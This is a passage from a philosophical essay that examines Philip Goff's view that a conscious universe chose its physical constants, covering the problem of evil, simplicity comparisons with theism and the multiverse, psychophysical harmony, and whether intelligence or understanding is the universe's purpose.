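Cawdron recommends that cosmopsychists instead give up the claim that the universe is perfectly good. A universe with both good and bad impulses could want life to exist and still permit cruelty. He rejects several alternatives. Freya Mathews has proposed that the universe shares all our suffering, but Cawdron objects, as Albahari did about Fiona's fear, that the universe would not feel it as we do. The universe might know nothing of its creatures, but then it could not have planned for them. Natural disasters might express the universe's anger at human wrongdoing, but they kill infants as well as murderers, and lightning aimed at wrongdoers would express that anger more clearly.

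Some Christian philosophers blame natural evil on fallen angels. In *The fall of the cosmic mind*, Cawdron (2024) suggests that Christians who doubt this explanation could instead hold a conscious universe morally responsible.

Cawdron argues that a flawed universe also makes human flaws easier to explain, because we could have inherited them from it. This isn't much of an advantage, since natural selection already explains a good deal of human selfishness and aggression. And the worse the universe's motives may be, the less reason we have to expect it to choose life because life is good.

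The philosopher Stephen Law takes the idea of bad motives further in his evil-god challenge. He asks theists why an all-powerful, perfectly good God is more probable than an all-powerful, perfectly evil one. The good in the world counts against an evil God just as suffering counts against a good one. Believers in an evil God can also reverse the usual excuses, saying that this God gave us free will so that we could do real wrong, and children to love so that we would grieve when they died. If we dismiss these excuses as absurd, we need a reason to take the usual ones more seriously.

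Goff agrees that an all-powerful good God and an all-powerful evil God face mirror-image problems, and he rejects both. He also argues that an evil God is a more complicated hypothesis than a good God of limited power. He thinks an evil mind must have faulty judgement or irrational desires, so its defenders would have to describe these faults in enough detail to predict a world like ours.

An evil universe of limited power is harder for Goff to rule out. It too would choose constants that permit life, because nothing can suffer without life, and its limits could explain why there is so much happiness. So neither fine-tuning nor the mixture of good and bad in the world would favour Goff's good universe over an evil one. He can appeal only to his claim that minds are drawn to what they recognise as good unless something interferes. People who think a mind could recognise the good and not care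 about it have little reason to expect a good universe rather than an evil or indifferent one.

### Whether we can predict a cosmic mind

Goff relies on the same claim to answer Elliott Sober, who objects that we know how human designers behave but not how cosmic ones would. Donahue, in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, uses the cheating poker dealer to explain why this knowledge matters. Three royal flushes in a row are evidence of cheating only because we know that cheats want royal flushes.

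One reply is that Sober's objection would rule out too much. Suppose the stars rearranged themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed, a statement of Christian belief. We would surely count that as evidence for God, though nobody has studied how gods behave. Donahue agrees that we can't be completely ignorant of what a God would do, but he points out that this doesn't show God would be likely to create life. To show that, he appeals to life's objective value, as Goff does.

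The philosopher Neil Manson raises a different difficulty, which is that an all-powerful God who wanted life wouldn't need to fine-tune any constants. Such a God could create minds without bodies, or use miracles to keep animals alive under laws that would otherwise kill them. Goff's universe can do neither, so if it wants life, it has to get the constants right. His hypothesis may therefore predict fine-tuning better than traditional theism does.

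### One universe, one God or many universes

Goff also claims that his view is simpler than its rivals. He distinguishes between the number of things a theory says there are and the number of kinds of thing. If you believe in more electrons than I do, your theory has more things in it. If you believe in thirteen kinds of particle and I believe in twelve, yours has more kinds, which Goff thinks is the greater cost. By his count, the three hypotheses add the following to the physical universe:

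| Hypothesis | New things | New kinds of thing |
|---|---|---|
| God | One | A thing that is immaterial and exists necessarily |
| Multiverse | A vast number of universes | None |
| Universe as agent | None | None, though the universe has extra mental properties |

Goff thinks that if someone already believes the universe is conscious, making it an agent adds almost no complexity to the theory. A conscious universe that doesn't act for reasons would need many basic powers to produce everything physicists observe, while an agent needs only one, although that power involves both recognising reasons and responding to them. Goff accepts that a full description of the agent's limits would be as complicated as the laws of physics, because the laws describe those limits.

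Goff admits that the ability to foresee the future complicates the theory much more. If only about one combination of constants in 10¹³⁶ permits life, a multiverse needs roughly 10¹³⁶ universes to make life likely. But a universe that had to pick out that combination would need a similar number of options and would have to represent the complete future of each, so its mind would contain about as many histories as the multiverse contains universes.

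Goff replies that the histories are properties of one thing we already believe in, whereas the other universes in a multiverse are vast numbers of extra things. That is a real difference, but supporters of a multiverse hope to derive all those universes from a few laws of the kind physicists already study. If John Leslie is right that our own universe is only something a divine mind is thinking about in full detail, there may be no difference, because a mind that foresaw every history completely would have produced a multiverse.

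Foresight also fits badly with Russellian monism, the view that experience is the inner nature of what physicists describe. There were no stars or animals in the Planck epoch, so a detailed awareness of future ones couldn't have been their inner nature. Goff would have to find some other physical structure at that time as complicated as the awareness, or accept a mental feature that goes beyond the physical world. If he accepts such a feature, he loses much of his advantage over theism.

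Chan and Chan dispute Goff's claim to simplicity by counting the facts his view leaves unexplained. They argue that he has to accept the existence of the universe, the laws of physics and the limits on the universe's power without explanation, whereas a theist can explain the universe and its laws by God's choice. If the three facts are independent, each one makes Goff's view less probable. But Chan and Chan count one fact twice, because on Goff's view the laws describe the limits.

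They still have a point about unlimited power. By 2025, Goff conceded that a limited God is slightly more complex than an unlimited one, though he thought the added complexity was justified because it helps explain suffering. That would be right if he only had to add limits. But he combines unlimited foresight and perfect judgement with very little power. If unlimited qualities are simpler, as Swinburne argues, this combination is oddly uneven, and if they aren't, Goff loses his reason for supposing that the universe's judgement is perfect.

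### Whether the cosmic mind needs explaining

The biologist Jerry Coyne objected in 2018, on his website Why Evolution Is True, that Goff's argument is circular, because the laws of physics are supposed to limit the universe's mind and that mind is supposed to explain the laws. Goff avoids the circle because his universe chose only the numbers in its laws, not their form. But he then has no explanation for the early laws, or for why they gave an agent control over exactly the numbers that matter for life.

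*Consciousness and Fundamental Fine-Tuning* develops a similar objection from a neglected argument by the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. It calls the precise features that something must have before it can fine-tune anything "fundamental fine-tuning". To choose life, Goff's universe must recognise value, foresee the results of its choices and be able to change its constants. The paper concludes that Goff can't explain why the universe has all these features.

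Goff rejected a mindless disposition towards the right constants as a fluke, but we can also ask why the universe has a mind that responds to value rather than one that responds to nothing. He could reply that every explanation has to stop somewhere, but a defender of the mindless disposition could say the same. His answer is that such a mind is simple to describe and that the description doesn't mention life. This makes the fluke less striking without removing it. We also can't compare it with the fluke in the constants, because physicists can calculate what would follow if a constant were different, but nobody knows what minds a universe might have had.

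Many physicists already suspect that the constants were not fixed at first and that random events in the early universe settled them. It is stranger that an agent could set them for 10⁻⁴³ seconds and then lost that power forever, and Goff needs to explain this timing too. He can't say that the agent gave up the power for a good reason, because a universe that cared about its creatures would have every reason to keep it.

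### God by another name

Coyne, an atheist, says the only difference between Goff's universe and the God of Abraham is that the universe is less powerful. Snoke, who defends belief in the God of the Bible, agrees that Goff has proposed a god. He compares it to the gods of paganism, and says he doesn't mean this as an insult. In his view, Goff and Christians no longer disagree about whether there is a God, only about what God is like.

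Snoke also argues that there is no middle ground between a universe without purpose and God. A purpose requires a mind that is aware of its goal, he says, and if that mind foresees everything, the problem of evil returns. But a mind might foresee something and be unable to prevent it, as a doctor may know that a patient will die and be unable to help. Snoke would have to show that Goff's universe could have done better, which Cawdron tries to show.

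There were good reasons not to call the universe God as Goff described it in 2019. It was physical, it might not have existed, and it shaped its own later condition without making anything else. By 2025 Goff himself was calling it a pantheistic God of limited power. The change of name doesn't affect the arguments. People who reject God only because of suffering may find Goff's universe easier to believe in, but those who see no evidence of a mind without a brain have the same reason to reject a universe that makes plans as they have to reject God.

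## Whether intelligent life is the goal

Even if God or the universe chose the constants, we would still need to know what the goal was. Goff says in his interview with the Templeton Foundation that the evidence points towards life, intelligent life, and creatures that consciously understand the world around them, but fine-tuning supports only part of that list.

### Chemistry, life, minds or understanding

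Fine-tuning bears directly on complex chemistry, and on life insofar as life depends on chemistry, but not on consciousness or understanding, because the equations of physics contain no terms for feelings. If philosophical zombies (beings physically identical to us but without consciousness) are possible, a universe full of them could have exactly the same physical constants as ours.

Consciousness in general is also an odd goal for a cosmopsychist to propose, because a conscious universe has experience before it has any stars. If it chose its constants for the sake of minds, it must have wanted a particular kind, such as minds that understand things.

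The philosopher Neil Sinhababu thinks we should ask why the universe is hospitable to morally valuable minds, rather than to life. *Are the Psychophysical Laws Fine-Tuned?*, a reply to him, explains that he sees no moral importance in being carbon-based or "somewhat squishy". Whether minds exist depends on both the physical constants and the psychophysical laws, which link physical states to experiences. An all-powerful God could presumably have made those laws more permissive, so that much simpler things had minds.

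Goff's universe could not have produced conscious life on purpose if it controlled only the constants of physics. It would also have needed psychophysical laws that happened to suit the creatures those constants produced. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid asks why such laws apply to anything at all. A law might give experiences only to an arrangement of matter that never occurs, in which case nobody would feel anything.

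### Creatures whose pain feels pleasant

Evidence that minds are a goal has to come from consciousness itself, which is where Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett look for it in *Psychophysical Harmony*. They consider creatures that behave exactly as we do but whose pain and pleasure are swapped, and they call such a life "a pathetic farce". These creatures feel delight when they touch a hot stove, yet they scream and pull away.

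Natural selection would not eliminate these creatures, because they would leave as many descendants as we do. Biologists can explain why an injury causes a brain state that makes an animal withdraw. But Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* points out that evolutionary explanations of our consciousness assume we are not inverted in this way, so they can't explain why we aren't.

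Psychophysical harmony is the fit between what experiences are like and what they make us do, and pain is only one example. When you reach for a ball, your hands curve to fit it, and your experience gives you reason to believe something round is there. You might have curved your hands the same way while seeing a triangle or random static. We also describe our experiences correctly, as when we say that red looks more like orange than like green.

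Cutter and Crummett argue that even if the brain causes both the experience and the description, this doesn't explain why the description fits the experience. They compare it to a machine that makes a high-pitched noise whenever it prints "HIGH" and a loud one whenever it prints "LOUD". A common cause inside the machine could explain why each word always comes with the same noise, but not why the word describes the noise.

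Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett argue that most conceivable psychophysical laws would produce a mismatch between experience and behavior, and that the simplest might pair every physical state with an experience of the same buzzing sound. A God who cared about value would have a reason to prefer harmony between the two. In their example, atheism starts out ten times as probable as theism, but harmony is 50 times as probable if there is a God as it is if there isn't. Theism then ends up five times as probable as atheism. They consider 50 a very conservative figure, and they add that harmony may be equally good evidence for other views on which the universe aims at value.

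A multiverse helps less here than it does with the constants. We could not have found ourselves in a universe without life, but inverted creatures could observe and wonder about their universe just as we do.

The figure of 50 is hard to check because nobody can list the possible psychophysical laws. In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, Hedda Hassel Mørch considers only the fact that harmful things tend to hurt and beneficial things tend to feel good. She thinks chance would more likely than not have produced a different pattern, but she doesn't consider the actual pattern nearly as improbable as the values of the constants. Adding sight, hearing and thought makes the whole fit look less likely, though how much less depends on whether one simple principle could explain all of it.

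### Why anything understands what it does

In *Conscious thought and the cognitive fine-tuning problem*, Goff (2017) raised a similar puzzle about why thoughts suit actions. Suppose you walk to the fridge because you want a beer and believe there is one inside. If thoughts are experiences beyond what the brain does, you might have made the same walk while thinking about Mozart. Goff considered three explanations: divine intervention, laws of nature that involve value, and a basic capacity to respond to reasons.

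In *Why?* Goff relies on the capacity to respond to reasons and adds an argument from evolution, which he also set out in *Scientific American*. Natural selection favours whatever behaviour helps an animal survive. Judging by progress in AI and robotics, Goff thinks very complicated behaviour is possible without conscious experience. Evolution could therefore have produced biological robots that found food and avoided predators without understanding anything. He argues that it didn't because conscious organisms respond freely to what they are aware of, and so behave in ways that physics alone would not produce.

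These are the extra powers of the brain that Goff defended against Carroll. If neuroscientists traced conscious brain processes in enough detail and found no such powers, this part of his case would fail.

Even if consciousness has effects of its own, feelings need not lead to the actions they justify. An animal that enjoyed being burned would survive perfectly well if its enjoyment made it run from fire. To explain why feelings do lead to the actions they justify, Goff appeals to pan-agentialism, the view that even the basic constituents of matter have rational agency. In an interview with Big Think, he says that particles respond rationally to incredibly basic desires, though he doesn't think they deliberate.

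In the book, as Mapping Ignorance quotes it, a particle and a tiger have the same capacity to respond rationally. A particle has only simple inclinations, and it is rational for it "to do what you feel like doing". A tiger is aware of much more, so the same capacity leads it to hunt. When evolution produced animals with richer awareness, they could act on that awareness because matter had always responded to its experience. Goff suggests that the universe chose its constants to let matter realise this rational nature more fully. The goal would then be understanding, and chemistry and life would be steps towards it.

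The inference from rational particles to rational tigers is doubtful. People in a burning theatre may each sensibly head for the nearest exit and together block it. Similarly, every particle in a tiger could follow its own inclination while the tiger did something absurd. Goff therefore has to assume that the tiger as a whole also responds to reasons. Raymond Tallis, writing in Philosophy Now, sees a similar problem in deriving one cosmic purpose from countless small, conflicting ones, since he thinks predators and their prey hardly seem to share an aim.

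Pan-agentialism also weakens the case for a cosmic chooser in one respect. If matter responds to reasons by its own nature, thoughts and actions would fit together in any universe with brains, regardless of what set the constants. Goff can reply that the two ideas support each other, since rational matter would never come to understand anything in a universe containing only hydrogen. That makes understanding a plausible goal for the universe, but the evidence that it chose anything is still the fine-tuning of the constants.

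### Whether feeling and behaviour can come apart

These arguments assume that inverted creatures make sense. In *You Can't be Both a Qualia Realist & a Moral Anti-Realist*, Goff imagines one called Inverted Ian, who pursues what hurts him and avoids what he enjoys. Analytic functionalists define feelings by the behaviour that goes with them, so for them Ian is as contradictory as a married bachelor. If they are right, there is no harmony between feelings and behaviour to explain. But a mind that had exactly the experience of someone being tortured would surely be suffering, even if it had no body to pull away.

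Most physicalists think Ian, like a zombie, is imaginable but impossible. They say pain is a certain brain state, just as water is H₂O, and if that state is one that makes us withdraw, pain could not have done anything else. Cutter and Crummett agree that this identity would guarantee harmony, but they object that physicalism by itself implies only that pain is some physical state, not that it is one that makes us withdraw.

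Cutter and Crummett compare the physicalist to someone visiting an island of boulders that seem too heavy for anyone to move. If the visitor finds them in a neat circle like Stonehenge, he should conclude that people can move them after all. Likewise, Cutter and Crummett think harmony should make us doubt physicalism and suspect that somebody arranged the psychophysical laws.

The comparison is persuasive only if, for all we knew, pain could have turned out to be almost any brain state. A physicalist can reply that we learned what "pain" means from injuries and from wanting them to stop, so a state that made us seek out injuries was never a serious candidate for being pain. This reply partly commits the physicalist to functionalism, and not everyone will accept it. But harmony gives people who are already confident physicalists little reason to give up their view.

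Panpsychists can't easily use the reply, because many of them rejected physicalism on the grounds that zombies are possible. If matter could have had a different inner nature, it could presumably have had one that made touching a hot stove delightful and eating chocolate agonising. Cutter and Crummett quote Adam Pautz, who asks why we won this "experiential lottery".

### Pain that does the causing

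Mørch's answer requires no purpose. She thinks pain makes us try to avoid it because of how it feels. William James argued in 1890 that an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and drown in four or five minutes. Critics replied that he had assumed that enjoyment leads an animal to seek more of it. Mørch defends that assumption in *Phenomenal Powers*. If she is right, selection can explain why harmful things hurt, because animals that found eating painful would have tried not to eat and starved.

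Mørch imagines a woman called Maya who has never felt pain and knows almost nothing about it. When a cure lets her feel it for the first time, she can tell at once that she and anyone else who felt it would try to make it stop. She doesn't need to repeat the experience and watch what happens, as she would to learn how billiard balls behave. Some patients with pain asymbolia report pain that they have no urge to avoid, but they also say it doesn't hurt. Mørch suggests that part of the normal feeling is missing.

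This seems right about pain and trying, but it doesn't explain why trying leads to moving. Cutter and Crummett point out that we can conceive of a pain whose physical effect is to put out a candle on the other side of the world. A creature might enjoy a burn and try to keep its hand on the stove, but find that its arm always pulled away. It would survive as well as we do. Mørch accepts that we can't know in advance whether trying will succeed, but thinks the link between trying and acting may be partly intelligible too.

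If Mørch can close that gap, harmony will be a reason to believe that experience has effects by its own nature, not that the universe has a goal. She thinks her view leads to panpsychism or something close to it, since feelings are the only causes whose workings we seem to understand from within. She also allows that people who see no problem with theism could take the same facts to support either theism or her view.

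### A mostly empty universe

Intelligence hardly seems to be the purpose of the universe as a whole. Earth, the only place known to have life, contains roughly one part in 10²⁸ of the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Human beings have existed for about 0.002 per cent of cosmic history. Tallis adds that most of the universe is uninhabitable as well as uninhabited.

Big Think asked Goff why a universe that wanted minds took at least 10 billion years to produce any. He answered that the universe's power is limited, which is also how he explains suffering. This explains some of the delay, because stars had to make carbon and oxygen before rocky planets with life could exist. It may also explain much of the empty space, because in the simplest models of a universe that eventually collapses, a universe with only one galaxy's worth of matter would last less than a year.

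A common reply is that value doesn't depend on volume, since a child matters more than a lifeless galaxy. The reply is right about empty space, which harms no one. But if minds are valuable, more of them would usually be better, and there seems to be room for far more than we have found. Tallis cites Fred Adams's conclusion that the universe is "not fully optimized for the emergence of life". A universe that chose its constants to produce minds should have chosen better ones if it could. Goff can again appeal to limits on what the universe could do, or say that the best universe isn't the one with the most life.

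We don't know how rare intelligent life is. Life appeared on Earth fairly early, but it took more than three billion years to produce a species capable of astronomy, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in about another billion. This suggests that intelligence is much less likely to arise than life, though one planet is a very small sample. If astronomers found civilisations around many stars, the objection from rarity would be much weaker.

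The far future is more troubling because the last ordinary stars will probably burn out in about 100 trillion years, and on current theories the universe will then be cold and dark for vastly longer than it was ever bright. A lifeless ending wouldn't show that the universe never had a purpose, since a purpose can be fulfilled and then be over. But it fits badly with Goff's suggestion to the Templeton Foundation that the purpose is still unfolding. He thinks it unlikely that we live at its culmination. By similar reasoning, it is unlikely that we live very near its beginning, so his argument tells us little about how much is still to come.

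If we inferred the goal from what the universe contains most of, it would be empty space. Pautz jokes that we might as well believe in a God who loves cheese, given how much cheese there is. Cutter and Crummett reply, much as Swinburne does, that a mind that knows what is good has a motive to produce it, whereas we have no similar reason to expect a love of cheese. The case for intelligence as the goal therefore rests on the judgement that intelligence is good, and we should be a little suspicious of that judgement because we are intelligent ourselves. Even if it is right, the universe may want minds much greater than ours, as Mulgan's view allows.

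### Taking part in a larger purpose

Goff told the Templeton Foundation that he finds it deeply meaningful to see the small amount of good he does as part of a greater purpose, and that this stops him from focusing narrowly on his own interests. He accepts that many people live meaningful lives without thinking about the cosmos. Following William James, he thinks it can be rational to hope for somewhat more than the evidence supports. Believers can hope that when they fight for justice or try to become better people, they help the universe towards its goals.

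A purpose doesn't become yours just because something produced you to serve it. Suppose a couple have a daughter so that someone will take over the family bakery. She may have good reasons to become a baker, but her parents' plan doesn't settle whether she should. Likewise, if the universe had produced us to build as many machines as possible, that wouldn't by itself give anyone a reason to build one.

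Goff can answer that his universe wants what is objectively good, and that everyone has a reason to promote what is good. But then the reason comes from the goodness of the goal, and we would have it even if the universe wanted nothing. A cosmic purpose might add some hope that our efforts will succeed. On Goff's 2025 account, though, the creator can't intervene after choosing the constants, so it can't help us. It may have foreseen that history would be worthwhile overall, but things could still go very badly for us.

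It is also hard to serve a purpose without knowing what it is, and Tallis finds no comfort in an unknown one. Mapping Ignorance imagines someone who devotes their life to the supposed meaning of the universe, then learns from the cosmic mind that its purpose was completely different. Goff's advice to do good offers some protection against this, because years spent fighting injustice would not be wasted even if the universe's purpose turned out to involve only galaxies.
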